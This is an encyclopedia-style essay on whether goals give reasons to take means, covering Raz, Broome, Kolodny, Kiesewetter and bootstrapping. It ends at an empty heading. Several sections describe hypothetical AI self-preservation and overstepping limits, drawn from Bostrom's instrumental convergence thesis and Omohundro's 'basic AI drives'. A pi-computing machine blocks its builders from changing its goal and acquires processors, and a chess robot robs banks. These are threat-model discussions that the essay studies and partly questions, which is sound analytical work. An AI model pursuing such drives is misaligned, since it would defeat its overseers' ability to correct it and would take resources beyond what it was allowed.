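# Whether having a goal gives an agent reason to take the means, and what follows when the agent did not choose the goal

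## What are goals, means and reasons?

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's goals. For example, a traveller who intends to catch an early train shows it by setting an alarm, and fails to show it if she believes only an alarm will wake her but doesn't set one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), almost all philosophers count instrumental rationality as part of practical rationality, and some have argued that it is the whole. Philosophers disagree about why having a goal should affect what an agent has reason to do.

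Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, described two thoughts that are in tension. The first is that a would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison someone just by making the killing a goal, so any reason to take the means seems to come from the worth of the goal. The second is that a person who fails to take the means to an evil goal is irrational in the same way as a person who fails to take the means to a worthwhile one, even if the failure is fortunate.

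The disagreement matters for a prediction about artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligent agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals "because they have instrumental reasons to do so". Artificial agents get their goals from designers or from training. If a reason to take the means depends on the worth of the goal, or on the agent's own decision to adopt it, these agents may not have the reasons Bostrom had in mind.

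### A doctor, a poisoner and a machine that computes pi

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant compared the rules a physician follows to make a patient healthy with the rules a poisoner follows to make sure a victim dies. Each set of rules serves its purpose perfectly, so Kant called them "of equal value in this respect", although the physician's goal is good and the poisoner's is bad. Suppose that each needs a certain drug, and that each chose the goal and could still give it up. Kant thought that people can always free themselves from such a rule by giving up its purpose.

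A third agent is an artificial intelligence that Bostrom imagined. Its only final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake, is to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely. Suppose that builders give a machine this goal, which it did not choose and may be unable to give up. Computing digits of pi harms nobody in itself, and past a certain point it does little good. Besides calculating, the machine can acquire more processors and block any attempt by the builders to change its goal.

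### Dispositions, desires and intentions

A goal is what an agent is set on bringing about. Being set on something is more than being disposed to bring it about, although the simplest theory of desire says that to desire something is just to be disposed to act so as to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains the usual objection, which is that a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but need not desire to. Many philosophers therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about.

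This account still counts too many states as desires. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault. The belief makes the player nervous and so disposes the player to serve that way, but the player does not want to double fault. Some philosophers answer that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and the nervous player's belief does not have that function.

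Desire in turn does not amount to intention. Someone can, without any confusion, want an expensive car for years and not intend to do the kind of work that would pay for it. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) describes Brian, who talks to friends about marrying Lisa, writes about it in a diary and glows when the subject comes up. Lisa still has to ask whether Brian merely wishes to propose or has decided to.

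Michael Bratman, whose account of intention most later writers start from, holds that an intention commits a person to acting, whereas even their strongest desire need not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out his view, an intention controls conduct, people tend to keep it without reconsidering, and it guides their further thinking about means. Most intentions begin as partial plans. For example, someone who intends to move to Alaska has decided to go but must still work out how.

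Whether a machine can have any of these states depends on which theory of them is right. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss computer characters that researchers placed in a simulated town in 2023. One character's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the program went round the town inviting residents and collecting their suggestions. If desires are dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy them given one's beliefs, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this program has desires and some much simpler systems may too. If a desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, a machine without conscious experience has no desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes that inconsistent answers from a language model would count against its having real beliefs and desires, but treats the question as largely empirical.

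Bostrom's argument requires less than either side of that debate might suppose, since it allows for a powerful "optimization process" with no clear counterpart of human belief or desire. For the pi machine, we need only assume that it keeps some record of which actions lead to more digits and selects its actions accordingly. This gives the machine a goal but may not give it an intention in Bratman's sense, because a machine that worked out its best action afresh at every moment would keep pursuing digits of pi without ever settling on a plan.

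### Kinds of means

Philosophers usually reserve the word "means" for actions. In their usage, the means to computing more digits is acquiring the processors, whereas in everyday speech it would be the processors themselves. An action can serve a goal by causing it, as flicking a switch lights a room, or by being part of it, as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata. It can also meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it, or remove a threat, as getting vaccinated keeps illness from interrupting a school year. Blocking a change of goal serves the goal in this last way, by preventing something that would stop the computing.

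A means is necessary if the agent cannot reach the goal without it, and sufficient if taking it guarantees the goal. In one of Raz's examples, he is sitting at his desk and has reason to be in Oxford. Getting out of the chair is necessary for getting there, but not sufficient. For someone with a job waiting in Alaska, flying there and sailing there may each be sufficient, in which case neither is necessary. Many means are merely helpful, which is to say that they are neither necessary nor sufficient but raise the chance of success or let the agent achieve more. Whether an action is a means to a goal, and of which kind, depends on circumstances. In another of Raz's examples, buying an air ticket is a means to visiting a grandmother on Easter Island, but not on a day when a strike has grounded the flights.

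Acquiring more processors can be either necessary or merely helpful to the pi machine's goal. It is necessary if the machine has reached the limit of its hardware and will never complete another digit without them. It is merely helpful if the machine's present hardware will keep producing digits for as long as it runs, and more processors would only produce them faster. In either case, the machine may adopt acquiring processors as a subgoal, which is a goal pursued for the sake of another goal. A subgoal has its own means. If processors cost money, for example, getting money is a means to acquiring them.

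### What an agent has reason to do, and what makes it coherent

In everyday use, "reason" can just mean a cause, as when people give the reason for a storm. In that sense, the reason the pi machine bought processors might be a line in its code. The philosophical dispute is about reasons in another sense, considerations that count in favour of an action. Other considerations can outweigh such a reason. For example, a doctor has a reason to prescribe a drug that would relieve a patient's pain, even when the danger to the patient's heart is a stronger reason not to. Saying that an agent has reason to do something is therefore a weaker claim than saying that the agent ought to do it.

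Someone who asks whether an action is rational may be asking what the agent has reason to do, or what would make the agent's intentions and beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these questions with the case of a madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything else and intends to start one. He knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for starting the war. If he intends to press it, his intentions and beliefs fit together perfectly.

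Whether the madman also has reason to press the button depends on what gives anyone reason to have a goal. On a desire-based theory, agents ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires taken together, so the madman ought to press it. On a value-based theory, reasons for goals depend on what is worth achieving, regardless of what the agent wants, so the madman presumably has no reason to press the button. Whether he is coherent does not depend on which theory is right.

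Even if desires are the only source of reasons, what it is coherent for someone to intend can differ from what they have reason to do. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Intending to mix the contents with tonic fits the person's other attitudes, but if reasons depend on the facts, the person has no reason to drink petrol. Or suppose a smoker whose strongest desire is for health intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette, and so intends to light one. The two intentions fit each other, which philosophers call local coherence, but they clash with that desire, so the smoker's attitudes as a whole lack global coherence.

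Suppose the madman still intends the war and still believes that there will be no war unless he intends to press the button, but does not intend to press it. The world is better off, but the madman is instrumentally incoherent because he intends a goal and does not intend what he believes he must intend to achieve it. A doctor who intended a cure but did not intend to give the only treatment would have the same fault. The standard definition covers only means that the agent believes are necessary, because someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly may be planning to sail. So the pi machine would be incoherent if it kept its goal and passed up processors it believed were necessary. Under this definition, it would not be incoherent if it passed up processors that would merely help, and some philosophers think the definition is too narrow for this reason.

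### Two accounts of where the reason comes from

According to transmission theories, reasons to take the means derive from reasons for the goal. If the doctor has reason to cure the patient, the doctor has the same reason to obtain the drug. If nothing counts in favour of the poisoning, it gives the poisoner no reason to obtain anything. Transmission theories leave open what gives reason for the goal, so both value-based and desire-based theorists can accept them. Raz combines transmission with a value-based view, on which people have reason to facilitate worthwhile things even when those things are not their goals.

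According to intention-based theories, adopting or holding the goal itself makes a difference. Some of their defenders think that it can create a reason to take the means, but John Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds this suggestion "not credible". Christine Korsgaard, developing Kant's view, holds that to will a goal is to commit oneself to realising it, which includes taking the means. Others claim only that rationality requires the agent to be coherent, which the agent can achieve by either taking the means or dropping the goal.

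### The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses

Bostrom defended two claims about artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so on this view a superbly intelligent machine could care only about pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that having certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

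Bostrom listed five of these convergent means. One is self-preservation, because a pi machine that is still running next year can compute more digits. Another is "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's final goals as they are, because a machine with a new goal would stop computing pi. An agent will still change its subgoals freely as it learns more. Bostrom thought that goal-content integrity was in a sense more basic than survival for software, which can make exact copies of itself and so loses little when one copy is destroyed. The remaining three are cognitive enhancement, which would improve the machine's plans; better technology, which would get more digits from each processor; and the acquisition of resources, which would give it more processors.

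Stephen Omohundro put forward the underlying idea earlier. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources and using them efficiently, and protecting the system's utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes. A later text on Omohundro's site, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), applies the argument to a chess-playing robot. The robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so even a harmless goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Filing a tax return, for example, serves many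 different goals, but people don't have a drive to do it.

Kant similarly observed that parents cannot know what goals a child will come to have, so they make sure the child learns many skills that are useful for "all sorts of arbitrary ends".

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis combines a claim about what would help agents reach their goals with a claim about what agents are likely to pursue. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis as applied to power but doubts how much it can predict.

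Bostrom gets from the first claim to the second by arguing that the agent has an instrumental reason to seek what would help, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise this reason. Bostrom set aside whether the resulting behaviour would be justified, so a value-based theorist need not accept that these are reasons. Instrumental coherence is a closer match, but not an exact one. The standard definition of incoherence involves means that an agent believes necessary, while a convergent means need only raise the chances of success, as extra processors do for a machine calculating pi that could manage without them.

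## Must a goal be worth pursuing before there is reason to take the means to it?

If having a goal alone gave someone reason to take the means, people could create reasons just by making decisions. A poisoner would gain a reason to get the drug by deciding to commit the murder. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) objects that creating reasons this way conflicts with the role of reasons in guiding deliberation and choice. It describes the transmission of reasons from goals to means as a "familiar and promising" alternative.

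In Thomas Nagel's example, if thirst gives a person reason to drink, it also gives them reason to do whatever makes drinking possible, such as going to the tap. Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, finds wide agreement that reasons can pass from goals to means in this way, but no agreement on the exact principle. The right principle is hard to find because simple ones imply that people have reason to do absurd or terrible things.

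### Raz's facilitative principle

Raz assumes that the value of a thing gives everyone reason to engage with it and to respect it. If canoeing down the Colorado River is worthwhile, everyone has some reason to do it, including people who have never thought of it. His facilitative principle extends such reasons to the means. When people have an undefeated reason to do something, they have reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would facilitate it. A reason is undefeated if there is no better reason to do something else.

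Suppose someone has an undefeated reason to be in Oxford. He then has a reason to drive there, a reason to take the train and a reason to ask a friend for a lift, but no reason to do all three. These reasons can differ in strength from each other and from the reason to be in Oxford, because each plan has its own advantages and drawbacks. He has reason to take a particular step, such as filling the car with petrol, only if he has adopted the plan that includes it.

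The word "undefeated" matters in another of Raz's examples. He can see one of three films today, all of them worth seeing. A and B are equally good choices, and both are better than C. He has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B. He has no reason to buy a ticket for C, although he still has some reason to see it. If he buys the ticket for A, the case for seeing A becomes stronger, and he no longer has reason to buy one for B.

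The facilitative principle doesn't mention the person's goals. To defend this, Raz describes Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She feeds the child when its crying disturbs her or when she fears prosecution. She clearly has reason to feed the child, and he thinks it makes no sense to say that she has no reason to buy food. The same goes for things she could blamelessly pass up. She has reason to read Conrad's *Lord Jim* even if reading Hardy would be just as good, so she has reason to do what would make reading Conrad possible.

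Annabel's case shows that people can have reason to take the means to something that is not their goal. It doesn't show that goals never create reasons, because there could be reasons of both kinds. To argue that goals never do, Raz relies on the would-be murderer, whose goal he thinks gives no reason to buy poison, not even one that other reasons outweigh. Raz thinks failing to take the means to a goal is irrational because the person's capacities are not working properly.

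The principle gives everyone an enormous number of reasons, since there are far more worthwhile things than anyone could pursue. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz considered the worry that people would then be irrational most of the time, because they do not intend to act on most of these reasons. He answers that someone can have a reason to do something and not intend to do it without being irrational. For example, he had reasons to spend the next spring holiday on a Greek island, to spend it in the American Southwest, and to stay at home and write, but he should do only one of these.

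### Necessary and sufficient means

Simpler principles make it easier to see what can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests three, which differ in how much passes from the goal to the means:

- **Ought:** if you ought to achieve the goal, you ought to take the means.
- **Strong reason:** if you have reason to achieve the goal, you have an equally strong reason to take the means.
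- **Weak reason:** if you have reason to achieve the goal, you have some reason to take the means.

Each has one version for necessary means and one for sufficient means, so there are six principles in all.

Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska and can get there by flying or by free passage on a merchant ship. Flying is a sufficient means, but the ticket costs more than the job pays, so it is false that the person ought to fly. This example refutes the ought principle for sufficient means. It does not refute the weak principle, because we can say that there is some reason to fly but the cost outweighs it.

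Broome gave a harder case, in which you have reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could eat the lunch in front of you, or you could kill yourself. Either would be sufficient, so even the weak principle implies that you have some reason to kill yourself. Broome thinks you plainly have none.

Necessary means can be just as objectionable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is reason to improve a college's policy, but any change needs a unanimous vote and one old don opposes every change, so improving the policy requires killing him. Both the strong and the weak principles imply that there is a reason to kill him. The ought principle may avoid implying that anyone ought to kill him, because the need for a murder is a good reason to leave the policy alone, and so it may be false that anyone ought to improve it.

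Other problems come from applying a principle more than once. In Ryan Millsap's example, Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is necessary for the display, so Kenny has reason to bake one. Baking a giant loaf is sufficient for baking a loaf, so he seems to have reason to bake a giant loaf. But a giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake.

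A common remedy is to say that only final reasons, which do not depend on the action's being a means to something else, give an agent reason to take the means. Kenny's final reason is for the display, or for whatever makes it worthwhile, and a giant loaf does not help with that. The remedy matters for any agent that works through subgoals. A machine might adopt getting money as a subgoal because money would buy processors. Selling the processors it already had would get it money, but its reason for getting money would not count in favour of the sale.

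Without such a restriction, a reason to do one thing can become a reason to do anything at all. Suppose you have reason to post a letter. You cannot post it without making it true that you post it or burn it. So if every necessary condition counts as a necessary means, you have reason to post it or burn it. Burning it is sufficient for that, so you have reason to burn it. The same argument works with any other action in place of burning. Kieran Setiya's definition of a necessary means blocks the argument at an earlier step. As Brunero explains, Setiya counts an action as a necessary means only if everything you could do as a means to the goal involves it. Posting or burning a letter is not a means to posting it, even though everyone who posts a letter does one or the other.

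The last of these problems concerns means that help bring about a goal but make no difference to whether it is achieved. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. If the doctor also gave Drug 2, it would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain. Giving Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief, but the patient would be just as well off without it. Any drawback to giving Drug 2, however small, would be enough to decide against it. This suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a weak reason that the drawback outweighs. Necessary means never have this problem, because the goal can't be achieved without them.

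According to the abstract of his *Instrumental Reasons* (2018) on PhilArchive, Niko Kolodny gave up on principles about necessary or sufficient means and proposed one he called General Transmission. As Brunero quotes it, a reason for a goal gives a reason for an action if there is some chance that the action, or part of it, would help to bring the goal about "nonsuperfluously". The strength of this reason depends on the reasons for the goal and on the probability that the action would help. Kolodny added that the reason for the goal must not come from General Transmission. The word "nonsuperfluously" deals with Drug 2, and the final condition deals with the giant loaf. But suicide would still be a way to stop feeling hungry, so General Transmission does not remove Broome's counterexample.

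### Professor Procrastinate

Kolodny refers to probability to deal with a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and he can, but if he accepts he will probably never write it. In a parallel universe, Professor Dispatch receives the same invitation and would probably write the review. For both, accepting is a necessary means to writing the review.

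Suppose that writing the review is worth 10, accepting but not writing it is worth -5 because it holds up the editor, and declining is worth 0. Suppose also that the chance of writing the review after accepting is 0.1 for Procrastinate and 0.9 for Dispatch.

| | Expected value of accepting | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastinate | (0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 5) = −3.5 | 0 |
| Dispatch | (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 5) = 8.5 | 0 |

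On these figures, accepting is better than declining only for someone with more than a one-in-three chance of writing the review. So Dispatch should accept, and it seems Procrastinate should decline. If so, the ought principle fails even for necessary means, because Procrastinate ought to write the review and cannot write it without accepting. The strong principle fails too, because the review would be worth just as much from either professor, but Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept.

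General Transmission allows for this difference. The simplest way to apply it is to multiply the value of the review by the chance of writing it, which gives Procrastinate a reason of strength 1 to accept and Dispatch a reason of strength 9. The risk of holding up the editor is a separate reason against accepting, with a strength of 4.5 for Procrastinate and 0.5 for Dispatch. Procrastinate therefore has some reason to accept but a stronger reason to decline.

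In 2015, Benjamin Kiesewetter defended the ought principle, arguing that Procrastinate ought to accept and ought to write the review. Jackson and Pargetter held that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and also that he ought to decline. He cannot do both, so their verdict conflicts with a principle Kiesewetter called Joint Satisfiability, which says that if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it must be possible to do both. Kiesewetter thinks giving up this principle would have serious drawbacks.

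The figures help show why his reply is attractive. Procrastinate could accept and write the review, which would be worth 10. Accepting comes out at −3.5 only because the calculation includes his likely failure to write, and it would be strange if he could get out of an obligation by being likely to neglect it. If his chance of writing were only 0.1 because of an illness, it would be much easier to agree that he ought to decline.

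White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, rejects this defence. Kiesewetter's argument relies on Joint Satisfiability and a principle about the transmission of reasons, and White argues that neither holds without qualification.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are considering different people's decisions. An editor deciding whether to press Procrastinate for an answer should use the figure of −3.5, because the editor cannot make him write. It is less clear that Procrastinate should use it, since whether he writes is up to him. Both sides can agree that he has some reason to accept the invitation, which is all the basic idea of transmission requires.

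### Reasons that may be too weak to mention

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, examine a principle they call Liberal Transmission, which states that if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to take any means to it, necessary or not. They object that this produces too many reasons. Suppose the president of a powerful country has a mild headache. Taking a pill would end it, but so would launching a nuclear missile that would kill the president and hundreds of thousands of other people. Liberal Transmission therefore implies that the president has a reason to launch the missile. Or suppose you have promised a friend a birthday surprise. You could keep the promise by cutting off your hand and giving it to your friend, so by the same principle you have a reason to do that.

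One could defend Liberal Transmission by qualifying the final reason. Perhaps the president has no reason simply to avoid pain, only a reason to avoid it in ways that do not burden anyone needlessly. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that there is always some ineffective, wasteful or terrible way of doing a thing, so every final reason would need a long qualification to exclude such means. They find this artificial, and it conflicts with ordinary judgements, such as that people have reason to keep their promises.

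Mark Schroeder, who defends a desire-based theory of reasons, accepts that the president has a reason to launch the missile. He thinks saying so sounds wrong because people normally mention a reason only if it is strong enough to affect the decision, so mentioning this one misleadingly suggests that launching the missile is worth considering.

Raz answered Broome with Schroeder's point that strong reasons against an action do not show that there is no reason for it. To test Broome's example, he imagined a person whose only reason to stay alive is to water a beautiful flower this evening. The flower pleases passers-by, but it will die tomorrow without water and within two days even with it. Since this person has so little reason to stay alive, Raz doubted it is still clear that avoiding hunger gives them no reason to die.

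Kiesewetter and Gertken have two replies to Schroeder. First, people do mention reasons that are far too weak to affect a decision. It sounds perfectly natural to say that there is a reason to save one painting, even when the reasons to save a thousand other valuable paintings instead massively outweigh it. Second, speakers can cancel the misleading suggestion by announcing that "reason" will include reasons too weak to matter, and Kiesewetter and Gertken still find it very implausible that a headache gives the president a reason to launch a missile. They regard this as a considerable disadvantage of Liberal Transmission, but not a full refutation.

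The flower example suggests that we can tell a weak reason from no reason by reducing the opposing reasons until even a weak one would be noticeable. By this test, there is no reason to give Drug 2, since giving it is pointless even when it costs almost nothing. There does seem to be a reason to launch the missile, since the president would have one if launching it harmed nobody, cost nothing and cured headaches. But this does not settle the dispute in Schroeder's favour, because a harmless missile would be a good means, and opponents of Liberal Transmission can accept that there are reasons to take good means.

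This is roughly what Kiesewetter and Gertken propose. In their view, reasons for a goal pass to necessary means and to the necessary parts of an optimal way of achieving the goal. How good a means is depends on its effectiveness, its efficiency, and whether it interferes with other things the agent has reason to do. The president has a reason to take the pill because it is the best cure available.

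They add a principle they call Generic Instrumental Reason. If you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to take means to doing it, but not necessarily a reason to take each particular means. They compare this case to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved between two equally attractive piles of hay. The donkey had decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, but no decisive reason to eat the left one or the right one. It could have eaten either, because either would have been a way of doing what it had decisive reason to do.

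Defenders of Liberal Transmission can point to means that are poor but better than nothing. Suppose someone needs rescuing from an island, and you could take a boat or swim for several exhausting hours. There is more reason to swim than to do nothing, so there seems to be a reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that "more reason" can mean only that one option is preferable overall. There is more reason to touch your nose than to kill an innocent person, but that does not imply any reason to touch your nose. In the rescue, the reason to take some means counts against doing nothing, which is enough to make swimming preferable.

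They give a similar answer to an argument about motives. A president who launched the missile to cure a headache would be acting for a reason, which might suggest that there was a reason to launch it. They reply that the president had reason to take a means to end the headache, and launching the missile would be a way of doing that. In their view, this is enough for the president to be acting for a reason, even if there was no reason to launch the missile.

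The two sides agree about what to do in all of these cases. They disagree about how many reasons there are, which affects what follows from the claim that an action would be useful. Suppose there is reason to compute more digits of pi, and the pi machine could buy processors or steal them. Under Liberal Transmission, the machine has a reason to steal them, although other reasons may outweigh it. Under Kiesewetter and Gertken's principles, if buying them is the better way, the machine has a reason to buy processors and no reason to steal them.

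### Value and desire as the source of the reason

None of these principles explains what gives anyone reason to pursue a goal in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could not be the whole truth about reasons, because without other reasons there would be nothing to pass on to the means. Raz thinks the first reasons come from value, but he expects much of his argument to hold if they come from somewhere else.

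If reasons come from value, a worthless goal gives no reason to take the means to it, so the poisoner has no reason to obtain the drug. The poisoner's behaviour can still be intelligible, since people who pursue worthless goals do not act at random. In Raz's view, people who have a goal normally believe that it is worth having. The poisoner obtains the drug because of supposed reasons for the killing, and we can understand this without agreeing that those reasons are real.

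If reasons come from desires, even a worthless goal can give an agent reason to take the means to it. James Dreier proposed that if you desire something and believe that a certain action will get it for you, you ought to take that action. Read literally, this has the same fault as the ought principle for sufficient means. It implies that someone who wants to be in Alaska, and believes that either flying or sailing would get them there, ought to fly and ought to sail. It is safer to say that the desire gives some reason for each. A poisoner who wants the victim dead would then have some reason to obtain the drug, though a stronger desire to stay out of prison might outweigh that reason. Schroeder's theory also has this result. According to Kiesewetter and Gertken, Liberal Transmission plays a crucial part in that theory, so it would be a bigger problem for Schroeder than for most others if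 there were no reasons to take terrible means.

Value-based and desire-based theories agree that an agent has reason to take the means to a goal only if something besides the agent's decision counts in favour of the goal. On a desire-based theory, that must be a desire the goal would satisfy. But people can intend things that they do not want on the whole, like the smoker whose strongest desire is for health. If the cigarette satisfies no desire, a desire-based theorist should conclude that the smoker has no reason to light it.

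On the value-based view, the pi machine has reason to compute more digits, and so to take suitable means such as buying a processor, only while more digits would be of some use or interest. How firmly its builders fixed the goal makes no difference. The machine also need not believe that computing pi is worthwhile, so Raz's explanation of why the poisoner's behaviour makes sense may not apply to it. On the desire-based view, the machine has reason to take the means if it has desires, even when the digits are useless, but otherwise it has no reason of this kind.

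### Dreier's argument from Carroll's tortoise

Dreier argued for the desire-based side by adapting a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In the puzzle, Achilles asks a tortoise to accept that two sides of a triangle are equal. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that the two sides are equal to the same thing, but does not accept the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles could add premises forever without making progress, because the tortoise will not draw an inference from the premises it already has.

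The puzzle also has a practical version. Suppose the traveller with an early train to catch does not set her alarm because she never reasons from her goals to the means. A friend persuades her to adopt the goal of being instrumentally rational. This does not help, because she will not take the means to that goal either. She needs a disposition to take the means to her goals, and she cannot get it just by acquiring another goal.

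Dreier concluded that nobody can give reasons to a person who will not reason from goals to means, so a person must accept instrumental rationality to be able to respond to reasons at all. He took this to support the view that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons", which appears to be a desire-based theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the last step does not follow. Even if people need a certain disposition to respond to reasons, that does not settle what they have reason to do. Annabel must be able to reason from goals to means in order to buy food for her child, but her reason to buy it could still come from the child's needs rather than from anything she wants. The original puzzle does not support a similar conclusion about belief. Someone who refuses to draw an inference may still have reason to believe its conclusion, because the evidence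 supports it.

The practical puzzle may cause trouble for a desire-based theory. If the requirement to take the means cannot depend on a further desire, then at least one requirement seems not to depend on what the agent wants. Opponents of desire-based theories use this to argue that there could be others, including moral ones. *Against All Reason?* questions whether there is a requirement to take the means at all. To count as a requirement, it would have to be something that we can reasonably expect of people and that they can violate. Some interpretations meet the first condition and some meet the second, but the paper argues that none meets both. If that is right, a desire-based theorist can keep reasons to take the means without accepting any requirement independent of desire, but can no longer claim, as Dreier did, that the requirement to take the means has a special status.

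## Can adopting a goal create a reason to take the means?

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper ought to take a can of beans and finds two equally good cans, one on the left and one on the right. She may intend to take the left can, but she doesn't have to. If she decides on the left can, transmission theories imply that she has a reason to reach left, because the beans are worth having, and an equally strong reason to reach right. They don't explain why reaching left seems to be the thing to do once she has decided.

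In *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning*, Stephen White imagines having time either to visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north, or to see a Van Gogh exhibition at the Art Institute, to the south. Both would be good ways to spend the afternoon. If he decides on the museum and then walks north, he wastes the afternoon going the wrong way. His mistake seems to lie in what he does, not only in how his intentions fit together. But if reasons pass from goals to means regardless of what he has decided, he has as much reason to go north as to go south.

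Deciding on something also seems to matter in a way that wanting it does not. Cheng-Guajardo (2014), in *The Normative Requirement of Means-End Rationality and Modest Bootstrapping*, mentions Julia, who would like to climb Everest but does not intend to. She may be perfectly rational in doing nothing to prepare. If she had decided to climb Everest and still did nothing, she would be undermining herself. The climb could be equally worthwhile and she could want it just as much in both cases, so her decision seems to make the difference. The simplest explanation is that deciding on a goal creates a reason to take the means.

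### The bootstrapping objection

Michael Bratman raised the main objection to this explanation in 1981 and again in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). If decisions created reasons, people could give themselves reasons to do anything they liked, as if lifting themselves by their own bootstraps. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) gives the example of a glass of petrol. You have no reason to drink it, but on this view you could acquire one by forming the bizarre intention of filling your stomach with any liquid at all.

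If deciding to do something gave an agent a reason to take each of the steps involved, it would in effect give the agent a reason to do the thing itself. White imagines deciding to rotate the square tiles on his bathroom floor by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. He would have to tear up the tiles, turn them and stick them down again. Taking all these steps is rotating the tiles, so if his decision gave him a reason to take each one, it would give him a reason to rotate the tiles. Similarly, a poisoner's decision to commit murder would create reasons to get the drug, put it in the victim's drink and serve the drink, and so in effect a reason to commit the murder.

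Broome (2001) concluded in *Are intentions reasons?* that intentions are not reasons. If they were, deciding to do something could make it mandatory even though nothing justified doing it beforehand. Broome still thinks intentions are essential for managing one's life, but he thinks they matter because of requirements of consistency. The poisoner could satisfy these by giving up the murder.

White also gives an argument that does not depend on these examples, which might be misleading because the reasons against murder and pointless building work are so strong. Whether there is enough reason to adopt a goal depends partly on the reasons for and against the means. For example, a holiday may not be worth taking if getting there means two days in airports. If adopting a goal strengthened the reasons for the means, it could make the goal worth adopting when it otherwise would not be. People would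 then need to know whether they were going to adopt the goal before they could work out whether to adopt it. Someone who thinks that reasons come from desires rather than value can also accept this argument, because what people want does not depend on what they have decided.

The argument shows that people deciding whether to adopt a goal should not count any reasons that adopting it would create. It is less clear that there could be no such reasons afterwards. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch, for example, you then have a reason to go, even though that reason did not count in favour of making the promise. But unlike a promise, a decision is usually something you can get out of just by changing your mind. Anyone who thinks that decisions create reasons has to explain how they can do so when the agent is free to decide again.

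### Decisions as tie-breakers

One reply, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to Mark Schroeder, is that the shopper's intention breaks the tie. Before she decided, she had equal reason to take either can. Her intention to take the left one is a further reason, so she now ought to take it and therefore ought to reach to the left. This need not mean that the poisoner ought to buy the drug, because a reason just strong enough to break a tie would not outweigh the reasons against murder.

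But a reason strong enough to break a tie should also be strong enough to outweigh a very small difference. Suppose the shopper has decided on the left-hand can, but the right-hand can costs a penny less. If her intention has any weight, it should outweigh some difference in price, and then deciding on the slightly worse can would make it the can she ought to take. This is a small case of what Broome and White object to. Schroeder's defenders could say that intentions count only in exact ties, but then they would have to explain why an intention that matters when the prices are equal stops mattering when they differ by a penny.

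It is also unclear what difference the extra reason would make. If the shopper changes her mind and takes the right-hand can, she does nothing wrong, presumably because her reason to take the left one went away with her intention. So the reason could count against her only if she still intended to take the left can but reached for the right one anyway. But someone who thinks only that intentions and actions should fit together would criticise her for that too, without appealing to an extra reason.

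John Brunero, who also denies that intentions are reasons, explains differently why decisions matter. If White has decided on the museum, he probably won't go on to Gilly's house after crossing the river, so crossing it would probably achieve nothing. On his view, White's decision affects which steps would be useful without adding to the case for the museum.

### Modest bootstrapping

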